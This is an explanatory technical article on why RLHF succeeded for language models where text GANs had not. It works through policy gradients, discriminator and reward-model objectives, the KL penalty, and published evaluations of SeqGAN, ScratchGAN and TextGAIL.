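# Why RLHF Worked for Language Models Where Text GANs Had Not

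## Text GANs and RLHF: the shared training loop and what differed

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text and can write by drawing words from those probabilities. Engineers usually train it by maximum likelihood, adjusting it so that each word in a large body of human writing becomes more probable given the words before it. Text GANs (generative adversarial networks) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both add a second network that scores the language model's writing, and both train the language model to write text that scores higher. In a text GAN, the second network learns to tell human text from machine text, while in RLHF it learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

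Text GANs and RLHF have almost the same training procedure but very different histories. Researchers published many text GANs between 2017 and 2020, but plain maximum-likelihood training kept giving better results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF for language models from OpenAI's 2019 experiments through ChatGPT in 2022 to models from Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. The reason RLHF succeeded where text GANs had not probably lies outside the training loop they share, and many things outside it changed in those few years.

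The network that writes text is called the generator in GAN papers and the policy in reinforcement learning papers. The network that scores the text is a discriminator in a GAN and a reward model in RLHF, and "judge" will refer to either one.

### Why text needs a policy gradient

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The program draws one at random, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole text y with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is therefore a product:

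π(y) = π(t₁) · π(t₂ | t₁) · π(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · …

Here π stands for the policy and the bar means "given". A prompt is text already in place when the drawing starts.

Maximum-likelihood training doesn't require sampling from the model. The next word comes from the corpus, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which changes smoothly with the network's weights. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a weakness of this method, called exposure bias. The model continues only human text during training but continues its own text in use, so early mistakes can lead it into contexts it has never seen. Training on the model's own samples, with a judge to score them, removes this mismatch.

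But drawing words prevents the generator from learning through the derivative of the judge's score. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) designed the original GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, for continuous data such as images. Their generator turns random noise into a picture through a smooth function, so the judge's score has a derivative with respect to every pixel, and through the pixels with respect to every weight of the generator. The derivative can show, for example, that a pixel should be slightly darker. Yu and colleagues point out that a slight change means little in text, because the vocabulary probably contains no token for it. No word is one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", for instance. After a tiny adjustment to the weights, the same random draw almost always produces the same word, so the score doesn't change. The derivative is therefore zero nearly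 everywhere, and the score jumps at the occasional points where the draw switches to another word.

The way around this is to differentiate the probabilities and leave the text alone. Let R(y) be the judge's score for text y. The average score of the policy's output is

J = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all texts y.

For any given text R(y) is just a number, and only π(y) depends on the weights. So the gradient of J is Σ R(y) ∇π(y). That sum runs over far too many texts to compute, but ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), and the substitution turns the sum into an average over texts that the policy itself writes:

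∇J = E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

E means the average over samples. The extra term b is a baseline, such as the mean score of the batch. A constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one, but it makes the estimate from a small batch much less noisy. The update makes texts that score above the baseline more likely and texts that score below it less likely. This method, called the policy gradient, doesn't need the derivative of the judge, so the judge could be a person or a piece of code. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works through each step of the derivation for language models.

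The price is a coarse signal. One number arrives for the whole text, with no indication of which words earned it. SeqGAN, an early and influential text GAN, estimates the worth of each word by finishing the sentence several times from that point and averaging the judge's scores. RLHF systems commonly train another network, the value function, to predict the final score from an unfinished text. (A few text GANs avoided policy gradients by using fully differentiable objectives, but the main line relied on them.)

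With this in place, both methods run the same loop:

1. The policy samples a batch of texts.
2. The judge gives each text a score.
3. A policy-gradient step shifts probability toward the texts that scored above the baseline.

The undated blog post *RL, GAN, and RLHF for Language Models* describes the GAN's discriminator as an "online trained reward model". That is a fair description of the code, but the discriminator and RLHF's reward model measure different things.

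### What a discriminator measures

A discriminator D takes a text and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text came from the corpus and not from the generator. The label it learns from records only where a text came from. Write p(y) for the probability of text y in the data and q(y) for its probability under the generator. The GAN objective of Goodfellow and colleagues is

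V = E over p of [log D(y)] + E over q of [log(1 − D(y))]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. SeqGAN's generator uses D(y) itself as the reward, which ranks texts in the same order.

The best possible discriminator follows in one step. A single text y contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and so

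D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

Suppose half the texts in a corpus are weather reports and half are recipes, while the generator writes weather reports 90% of the time and recipes 10%. If texts of the same kind are interchangeable, the best discriminator scores a weather report at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and a recipe at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The generator's average score is 0.40. A weather report scores 0.05 below that baseline and a recipe 0.43 above it, so the policy gradient moves the generator toward recipes. Once the generator's shares match the corpus, both kinds score 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, no text beats the average, and the policy gradient is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, where the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

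Recipes score higher than weather reports in this example only because the generator underproduces them. A discriminator's score is a ratio of frequencies, so it goes out of date as soon as the generator changes. If training froze the discriminator at 0.36 for weather reports and 0.83 for recipes, the generator's best move would be to write only recipes. A retrained discriminator would then score recipes at 0.33 and weather reports at 1. A GAN therefore keeps updating its discriminator on the generator's newest output. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator that trains too long against an old discriminator may collapse onto a few outputs, a failure now known as mode collapse.

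Training can also stall early, when the generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator can confidently reject all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that log(1 − D) then goes flat, so they switch to a different generator loss with a usable slope. The equivalent problem under a policy gradient, saturation, occurs when every sample receives nearly the same score, because R(y) − b is then close to zero for all of them.

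### What a reward model measures

RLHF replaces the GAN discriminator's judgment of where a text came from with a human judgment of which response is better. Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and choose or rank them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), raters picked the best of four responses because people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method became the standard recipe. Its raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

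The reward model r(x, y) outputs one unbounded number for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The training loss for a pair in which the rater chose y₁ is

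loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Minimizing the reward model's loss raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the largest effect on pairs the model had ranked in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

A GAN discriminator and an RLHF reward model learn from losses of the same logistic family, and an engineer could convert one into the other with few changes to the code. By the usual standards of data quality, preference labels are worse than real-versus-fake labels. Real-versus-fake labels are free and never wrong, whereas InstructGPT's preference labels came from paid contractors who agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

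The two labels lead to different targets, though. In the example of weather reports and recipes, if raters who see one of each choose the recipe 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores recipes 0.85 points higher. That gap is the same whether the policy writes recipes 10% of the time or 99%. Unlike a discriminator's score, the reward doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, so the reward model can be frozen. But the reward also never levels off at a matched distribution, so a policy that simply maximizes it will end up writing only recipes.

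RLHF therefore usually adds a term that ties the policy to its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)), summed over all responses y,

where ρ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. If the reference model writes recipes 10% of the time, a policy that writes them half the time sits at a distance of 0.51, and one that writes nothing else sits at 2.30. The full objective is to maximize

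E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))]

with prompts x from a dataset and responses y from the policy. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, and the second term is the KL penalty. Its optimum is a compromise between the reward and the reference model's own habits.

Ziegler and colleagues list three purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps some randomness in the output, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since they asked raters about style and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. The penalty thus does part of the discriminator's job in a GAN, which is to make generated text resemble real text. The discriminator learns to do this by training against examples, whereas the penalty relies on a reference model trained by maximum likelihood. Lambert reports that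 many later systems for reasoning tasks, where a program checks the answer, omit the penalty entirely.

### What changed at once

The table compares SeqGAN, presented at a conference in 2017, with InstructGPT. REINFORCE is the basic form of the policy gradient. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a later form that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates.

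| | SeqGAN (Yu and colleagues) | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Real or fake | Rater's ranking of responses |
| Judge updates | Co-trained, in alternation with the generator | Frozen while the policy trains; new comparisons can feed a later round |
| Starting model | Random weights, then maximum likelihood on the task's own small corpus | GPT-3, pretrained on internet text, then fine-tuned on human demonstrations |
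| Anchor | None during adversarial training | KL penalty with β = 0.02, plus continued training on pretraining text |
| Task | Unprompted: write another poem or speech passage | Prompted: respond to a customer's request |
| Optimizer | REINFORCE, with sampled completions to credit each word | PPO, with a value function |
| Size | One recurrent network; 16,394 poems or 11,092 speech paragraphs | Policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters; judge of 6 billion; 31,000 prompts |
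| Measure of success | Overlap with reference text; expert votes on whether a human wrote it | How often raters prefer the output to another model's |

Apart from the last row, which concerns evaluation, the table lists seven differences between text GANs and RLHF. If each difference had only two settings, there would be 128 possible systems, and this comparison covers two of them. It would be easy to give a convincing explanation of RLHF's success based on any one row, but the table offers no way to test it.

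The rows also affect one another. A discriminator has to keep training because the generator's text keeps changing, so the choice of label partly determines the row below it. Preference labels depend on the starting model. *RL, GAN, and RLHF for Language Models* points out that RLHF compares two of the model's own responses, so if the model is poor, both will be bad and the method will fail. A frozen judge relies on the anchor, because its scores mean little for text unlike anything the raters saw. Preference labels might do nothing for SeqGAN's small recurrent network, and a real-versus-fake judge might do quite well on GPT-3. Only experiments that change one or two rows and hold the others fixed can settle such questions.

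The last row is also hard to interpret because "failed" and "worked" refer to different tests. A text GAN is meant to reproduce a distribution, so a fair test has to measure variety as well as quality. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows that a test of quality alone can easily mislead, because a generator that repeats one good sentence forever gets a perfect score for overlap with the reference corpus. The paper therefore measures both quality and variety, and compares models across the whole range of trade-offs between them.

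InstructGPT's main result is that raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Raters in such a test compare responses to one prompt at a time, so a model that gave nearly the same good answer on every attempt would not be penalized for its lack of variety. Human text is also the target for a GAN, so the best its output can do is be indistinguishable from that text. Ziegler and colleagues found that raters preferred their model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries. This is a clear success by the standard of preference, though a discriminator could have learned to mark every one of the model's summaries as fake. They also caution that using the same pool of raters for training and evaluation shows that the model fits those raters, but not whether the ratings capture what people really want.

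So some of the contrast between the two methods may come from how they were evaluated, but not all of it can, because the text GANs did not win on quality alone either. Caccia and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of an ordinary maximum-likelihood model, so that it sampled the most probable words more often, and that was enough to beat the GANs on a quality-only measure.

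## SeqGAN and its successors, 2017 to 2020

Most later text GANs copied SeqGAN or tried to fix it. Its generator is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. Its discriminator is a convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors of different widths along a finished text and keeps each detector's strongest response.

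### How SeqGAN trained

Yu and colleagues started both networks from random weights and trained them in this order:

1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood on the corpus until it stops improving.
2. Sample texts from the generator, label them fake, and train the discriminator to tell them from corpus texts.
3. Sample a new text, and give each token the discriminator's average score over several sampled completions.
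4. Apply the REINFORCE update, with these averages as the rewards.
5. Sample fresh fakes, as many as there are real texts, retrain the discriminator on them, and return to step 3.

The completions in step 3 are Monte Carlo rollouts. Suppose the generator has written "The boat" and then draws "sailed". If completions that begin "The boat sailed" score 0.4 on average and those that begin "The boat sang" score 0.1, the update gives "sailed" four times the weight of "sang", even though the discriminator scores only finished texts. Rollouts take a lot of computation. With ten completions per token, a single 20-token text needs 190 extra samples.

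Training was sensitive to how updates alternated between the generator and the discriminator. When Yu and colleagues gave the generator many updates per round, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Giving the generator fewer updates per round made training stable.

SeqGAN tested its generator on an artificial language. A separate LSTM with random weights, called the oracle, produced 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. Because the oracle assigns an exact probability to every sequence, the generators were scored by the average negative log-probability of their tokens under it, so lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, the maximum-likelihood model 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. In a test on Chinese quatrains, 70 experts took SeqGAN's poems for human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the maximum-likelihood model's poems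 and 60% for real ones. These results were encouraging, and RankGAN, MaliGAN, TextGAN and LeakGAN all appeared in 2017.

### Saturation and mode collapse

Three of SeqGAN's four authors also worked on a survey of the field, *Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which describes two problems with the method. The generator stops receiving a usable signal when the discriminator becomes too strong, and its output loses variety.

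The example of the first problem, saturation, compares two discriminators that rank the same sentences in the same order. One gives three garbled sentences scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The other is much more confident that they are fake and gives them 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰. With the mean score as the baseline, the first discriminator's rewards are +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The best sentence under the second discriminator beats the baseline by only about 0.00000000007, so the resulting update is over a billion times smaller. The second discriminator is no worse at telling real text from generated text, but its confidence makes its scores useless as rewards.

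Saturation explains why SeqGAN needed likelihood training first. When Yu and colleagues cut that training to 20 epochs, far short of convergence, adversarial training was slow and unstable because almost every word the near-random generator chose earned the same low reward.

Several successors tried to fix the scale of the reward. MaliGAN replaced the score D with D/(1 − D) and standardized the rewards using their running mean and variance. The standardization probably matters more for saturation, since D/(1 − D) is almost equal to D when D is tiny. LeakGAN used only each text's rank within its batch, so both discriminators in the example above would produce identical rewards. These fixes restore the size of the update but can't guarantee that its direction is right. If a discriminator rates two sentences as almost certainly fake, with scores of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵, the difference between the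 scores may have little to do with which sentence is better English.

Mode collapse has a different cause. The discriminator scores one text at a time, so the tenth copy of a sentence in a batch gets the same score as the first. The generator therefore raises its reward by writing only the kind of text that scores best, until the discriminator is retrained and scores that kind lower. By then, the generator may no longer produce the other kinds.

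Small batches make this worse. If one in a thousand of the generator's texts is of some rare kind, a batch of 64 has a 6% chance of containing at least one. In the other 94% of batches, that kind gets no reward, and every update that makes common texts more likely makes it less likely. The policy gradient corrects for this on average over many batches, but a rare kind of text can disappear before enough batches have been sampled.

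Lu and colleagues found that SeqGAN drifted toward short sequences, which are easier to get right. They also measured repetition with Self-BLEU-5, which counts how often sequences of up to five words recur across a model's samples. On news sentences, the maximum-likelihood model scored 0.17, SeqGAN 0.27, LeakGAN 0.51 and TextGAN 0.96, so TextGAN was writing nearly the same thing every time.

### The temperature sweep

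SeqGAN's oracle score can't detect this kind of loss. With p for the oracle's distribution and q for the generator's, the score for a whole text is

−E over q of [log p(y)] = KL(q, p) + H(q)

H(q) is the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. A generator can therefore improve its score by matching the oracle more closely, which shrinks the first term, or by repeating itself, which shrinks the second. Suppose an oracle produces text A half the time and texts B and C a quarter of the time each. A perfect copy of the oracle scores 1.04, while a generator that writes only A gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.69.

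Yu and colleagues had chosen the measure to stand in for a person who reads samples and decides whether each one is natural. The poetry experts couldn't have caught the problem either, because reading samples one by one doesn't reveal it.

Caccia and colleagues showed how much this mattered by beating the GANs on quality alone with a lower sampling temperature. The temperature is a number that divides a model's raw outputs before they become word probabilities, so changing it requires no training. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 84%, 15% and 1% at a temperature of 0.4. The table gives oracle scores on the artificial language, with the GAN figures as reported in their own papers.

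| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL (a text GAN based on inverse reinforcement learning) | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.001, the model generates the same sequence every time, yet it has the best score in the table. Changing the temperature affected the score more than two years of apparent progress on this benchmark had.

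A GAN that has lost entropy resembles a likelihood model sampled at a low temperature, so comparing the two at a temperature of 1 can't separate the effect of better training from that of safer sampling. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at a range of temperatures and plotted its curve of quality against variety. If one model's curve lies entirely on the better side of another's, that model is better whatever balance of quality and variety a user prefers.

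They also tried to give the GAN a fair chance. Most of the official implementations they tested were prone to extreme mode collapse, so they wrote their own, based on SeqGAN. It included likelihood pretraining, a reward at every step, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus, and LeakGAN's methods of passing the discriminator's internal features to the generator and alternating between adversarial and likelihood updates. They could turn each of these on or off, and ran 300 trials per dataset to search for the best combination. For the likelihood model, they used the same code with adversarial training switched off and ran one sixth as many trials.

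The likelihood model still beat every policy-gradient GAN across the whole range of quality and variety, on both the artificial language and news sentences. On the news data, LeakGAN had a BLEU-5 score (overlap with real text, higher is better) of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU-5 score (overlap among the model's own samples, lower means more variety) of 0.51. The likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41, which is better on both measures. Cooperative training, a method that avoids the policy gradient, matched the likelihood model on the artificial language but not on real text.

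BLEU is a crude measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues tuned the likelihood model until its BLEU score matched that of real text, its sentences still made little sense. But the ranking was the same when they evaluated the samples with language models instead. One model, trained on real text, measured the samples' quality. Another was trained on the samples and tested on real text, which it predicts badly if the samples lack variety.

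Other groups reached similar results with different methods. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) compared SeqGAN's generator before and after adversarial training, using text from Wikipedia. They measured bits per character, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next character. The score rose from 1.85 to 1.99, so the typical probability of the correct character fell from about 28% to 25%. It kept getting worse as adversarial training continued. The best conventional language model of the time scored 1.19.

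This is close to a controlled experiment, since the network and the data stayed the same. Its weakness is that it measures how well a model predicts the next character of real text, which is exactly what maximum likelihood trains for. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, included human ratings, and their results are more favorable to GANs. They allowed 100 tuning trials per model and retrained the best version of each seven times. On a five-point scale for grammar and sense, where real sentences scored 4.27, the language model scored 3.37 and a SeqGAN with plain REINFORCE scored 3.49. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and the language model did better on the measures that account for variety. A version with SeqGAN's computationally intensive rollouts scored only 2.78.

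Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model, though their best SeqGAN was not convincingly worse. Part of the reason is that adversarial training had barely changed their best GANs. When they tuned for a measure that combines quality and variety, the best results came from the lowest available learning rate for the generator, which amounts to skipping adversarial training. Caccia and colleagues found the same pattern in their search, and saw the generator's entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial updates began.

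*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) repeated SeqGAN's original artificial-language test and scored whole sequences. SeqGAN again beat maximum likelihood on the oracle score, by 163.2 to 167.0 (lower is better). But it was clearly worse, at 10.1 to 7.1, on a symmetric distance, which penalizes a generator for the texts it wrongly leaves out as well as for the bad ones it produces.

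These comparisons also undercut the reason for building text GANs, which was to avoid exposure bias. Exposure bias should do the most damage in long texts, where early mistakes can accumulate. Yet likelihood training also did better than adversarial training on the longer news sentences, and Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training.

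### ScratchGAN

All the successful GANs in these comparisons began as likelihood-trained models, so it was unclear whether adversarial training could teach a generator to write at all. Semeniuta and colleagues had found that most policy-gradient GANs barely did better than chance without pretraining. The strongest attempt to do without pretraining was DeepMind's ScratchGAN, an LSTM generator trained from random weights using only a discriminator's scores (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019, *Training Language GANs from Scratch*).

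Its main techniques address the two failures described above. The discriminator is recurrent and scores every prefix of a text, so the generator gets a reward of 2D − 1 for each word. A sentence that is obviously fake as a whole may still have a plausible opening, and rewarding that opening gives the generator a useful signal early in training. Each word's total reward also includes the rewards for later words, multiplied by a discount factor for each step ahead. The best factor on the news data was 0.23, at which a reward three words later counts for about 1%. The most successful adversarial signal was therefore almost word-by-word, as the maximum likelihood signal is by default. On WikiText-103, a larger corpus of Wikipedia articles, the best factor was 0.79.

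ScratchGAN also used large batches of 512 sentences for news and 768 for WikiText-103. A kind of text that the generator produces once in a thousand samples has a 40% chance of appearing in a batch of 512, compared with 6% in a batch of 64. Finally, standard regularization methods such as dropout and weight decay kept the discriminator from memorizing the training texts, since it could then reject every new sentence, however good.

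De Masson d'Autume and colleagues started from a SeqGAN-like model without pretraining and added techniques one at a time to see which mattered. They measured the Fréchet embedding distance, which converts real and generated sentences into vectors with a separate network and compares the means and spreads of the two sets, with lower values being better. Larger batches gave the biggest improvement, and regularization also gave a substantial one. Together, the changes reduced the distance on news text from 0.084 to 0.015. Training was also stable, and none of 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed.

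Many other ideas failed or made no difference, including using several discriminators instead of one and training the discriminator five times per generator step. The discriminator quickly overfitted on small datasets, and SeqGAN's may have done the same because its corpora were so small.

ScratchGAN had mixed results against maximum likelihood. Its embedding distance was slightly better on both datasets, but its perplexity on the news data was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain about the next one. Scores from language-model graders also indicated that the likelihood model's samples were more varied. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had selected the best GAN by embedding distance and the best likelihood model by perplexity, and each model did better on the measure used to select it. Neither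 model produced well-written text. One ScratchGAN sentence ends "our families are coming from a friend of a family", and one from the likelihood model ends "we can be on the ball at the beginning of his debut".

The best version of ScratchGAN used word vectors already trained on other text, so it was not trained entirely from scratch. Even so, it is good evidence that real-versus-fake labels don't inevitably cause saturation and mode collapse, since better engineering removed the worst of both. But ScratchGAN only roughly matched a simpler method, and its networks were too small for the experiment to settle whether size was the real obstacle.

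### Were GANs overkill for text?

Parity might have been the most anyone could expect. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue on theoretical grounds in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* that making text hard to distinguish from a corpus is an indirect way of raising the likelihood of that corpus. Because a program can compute a language model's likelihoods, it may as well raise them directly.

The simplest case is a model that draws each word independently. A discriminator might detect that "the" is too rare in the generated text, and the generator would then produce it more often. If this procedure ever converged, the frequency of "the" would match its frequency in the corpus, which maximum likelihood finds in one pass by counting.

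The general argument works for any discriminator f that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be fake. Its advantage is the average of f on generated text minus its average on the training text. Suppose the advantage is at least a, for some positive a. Now build a new generator by marking down the suspicious texts:

q′(y) = q(y) e^(−a f(y)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-loss, the average negative log-probability of the training texts, changes by a times the average of f on those texts, plus log Z. Since e^(−u) is at most 1 − u + u²/2 for positive u, log Z is at most −a times the average of f on generated text, plus a²/2. The total change is therefore at most −a² + a²/2, or −a²/2, so any discriminator with a real advantage can be used to guarantee a gain in likelihood.

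In the earlier example of weather reports and recipes, the generator writes 90% weather reports and the corpus has 50%, so a discriminator that flags every weather report has an advantage of 0.4. Applying the formula cuts the generator's share of weather reports to 86% and lowers the log-loss by 0.15, more than the 0.08 the theorem guarantees. The converse also holds, within limits. If another model has a lower log-loss than the generator, the ratio between the two models' probabilities yields a discriminator with an advantage.

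The argument holds only under several conditions. One is that the discriminator and the generator are similar in power. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate what happens otherwise with a model of human ages that must be uniform from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood must set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower value would give that person a probability of zero. But the model then makes about 17% of people older than 100, which is easy to recognize as false. A lower maximum would be harder to distinguish from the truth but far worse in likelihood. The equivalence returns only when the model is flexible enough to incorporate whatever the discriminator detects, which makes the model larger. The gain in likelihood is also measured on the training texts and does not always extend to new ones.

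More important for SeqGAN, the efficient version of the theorem also requires the discriminator to judge a single next word after a prefix from the real corpus. This makes Z feasible to compute, because the sum covers only the vocabulary instead of every possible text. The efficient version therefore leaves out the feature of SeqGAN that was meant to cure exposure bias, a discriminator that judged whole texts the generator had written by itself.

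The theorem doesn't quite explain what went wrong, even where its conditions hold. If both methods have the same optimum, a GAN that starts at the likelihood solution should stay there, but Tevet and colleagues found that SeqGAN moved away from it and got worse. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes convergence, which is hard to achieve with GANs in practice, and that a full account would have to include optimization and mode collapse.

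An identity that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues recount helps to fill the gap. If the reward for a text is p(y)/q(y), its frequency in the data divided by its frequency under the generator, then the policy gradient is exactly the maximum-likelihood gradient:

E over q of [(p(y)/q(y)) ∇log q(y)] = E over p of [∇log q(y)]

With a perfect discriminator, MaliGAN's reward, D/(1 − D), equals the ratio of a text's probability in the corpus to its probability under the generator. Weighting generated texts by this ratio gives the same average gradient as maximum likelihood training on the corpus, but the gradient varies much more from batch to batch. Suppose a kind of text makes up 1% of the corpus and 0.01% of the generator's output. A batch of 512 corpus texts contains about five examples, so maximum likelihood gets a steady signal. A batch of 512 generated texts has only a 5% chance of containing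 one, which then gets a reward of 100, so MaliGAN gets rare, large updates. In a real GAN, the ratio is also only an estimate from a discriminator that is still learning.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found similar evidence in a small experiment. They trained a SeqGAN, then used its discriminator to adjust the generator's next-word probabilities by their formula, and the likelihood improved by at least the predicted amount. So the discriminator contained information that could improve the generator, even though SeqGAN's own updates tended to lower likelihood. Those updates had no limit on how far they could move the generator, whereas the formula takes one limited step away from the current model. The formula is the solution to the KL-penalized objective used in RLHF, with −f as the reward, the current generator as the reference model and β = 1/a. The missing KL penalty is therefore a plausible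 reason that SeqGAN's updates tended to lower likelihood, though none of these experiments tested it.

The theory is most convincing as an explanation of why text GANs were unnecessary. They were trained to imitate the corpus, and maximum likelihood could already train models to do that with a cleaner signal. Maximum likelihood on the corpus can't replace preference labels, because the corpus doesn't record which of two new responses a rater prefers.

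## TextGAIL: a text GAN built on pretrained models

The text GANs of 2017 to 2019 learned to write mostly from small corpora. By 2020, researchers could start from a model already pretrained by maximum likelihood on a large and varied body of text. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the generator and RoBERTa, a pretrained text-reading model with 125 million, as the judge. It trained the generator with PPO, the optimizer InstructGPT also used. But the judge still learned from real-or-fake labels and kept training alongside the generator, so TextGAIL tests how well the old objective works with newer tools.

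### How TextGAIL trained

Wu and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood on part of the task's data. They then alternated between training the generator and the judge, as in SeqGAN, but with several changes to make training more stable.

One change was a contrastive discriminator. Instead of scoring one text at a time, TextGAIL's judge reads a human text and a generated text for the same prompt and gives each a raw score, s_h and s_g. The generator's reward is the judge's probability that the generated text is the real one:

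reward = e^(s_g) / (e^(s_g) + e^(s_h)) = σ(s_g − s_h)

If the human text scores 3 and the generated text scores 1, the reward is 0.12. If the generated text scored 2.5, the reward would be 0.38. TextGAIL's judge is trained with the loss −log σ(s_h − s_g), which is the loss of an RLHF reward model with the human text always as the chosen response. The judge's labels, however, come from a different source than a reward model's. Wu and colleagues chose this loss because the ordinary discriminator's loss saturates quickly. They also standardized the rewards, as MaliGAN had.

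TextGAIL also mixed human texts into the replay buffer, which holds the texts for the next generator update. Human texts made up 30% of the buffer at first, and their share then fell steadily. Each had a fixed reward of 2.0, while the standardized rewards of generated texts averaged about zero. The policy-gradient update for a human text y is then 2∇log π(y), twice the maximum-likelihood gradient, so part of each early batch amounted to maximum-likelihood training.

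PPO limits how far each round of updates can go. Let A be a text's standardized reward and r its probability under the current generator divided by its probability at the start of the round. PPO maximizes

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take ε = 0.2, a common choice. If a text has a positive reward, the objective rises with r up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that, so there is nothing to gain from making the text more than 20% likelier in one round. For a text with a negative reward, the incentive disappears once its probability has fallen by 20%. PPO limits the speed of change but not the total distance, since 38 rounds of 20% growth would make a text about a thousand times likelier. TextGAIL had no KL penalty to limit the total distance.

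### Pretrained models were not enough

Wu and colleagues removed parts of TextGAIL one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested each version on CommonGEN, a task where the model has to write a sentence using a few given words, such as "field", "look" and "stand". They scored the output with BLEU-2, which measures overlap with human answers, and Distinct-2, the percentage of two-word sequences in the output that are different from one another.

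| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU-2 (higher is better) | Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.9 | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| Judge without pretraining | 16.9 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary discriminator | 17.3 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| No PPO | 111.1 | diverged | diverged |
| No human texts in the buffer | 132.6 | none given | none given |
| SeqGAN's method with pretrained models | 140.4 | diverged | diverged |
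| GPT-2 with maximum likelihood only | none given | 15.7 | 8.7 |

SeqGAN's method failed even with pretrained models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients and the large number of parameters to update. The full TextGAIL system beat likelihood training by only half a BLEU point, and that lead disappeared when they removed either the discriminator's pretraining or the contrastive comparison.

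This evidence covers one task and one older method, but a second group had similar trouble. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) built text GANs on the pretrained models T5 and BART and found that ordinary sampling made training unstable. The discriminator was part of the problem. When they trained one on summaries sampled at a temperature of 1, it gave human summaries an average probability of 0.79 of being human and gave the same generator's most probable summaries 0.76. It could therefore barely distinguish human summaries from the ones the generator was most likely to produce in practice. Scialom and colleagues got better results by sampling at low temperatures during training and reweighting the gradient to correct for the change.

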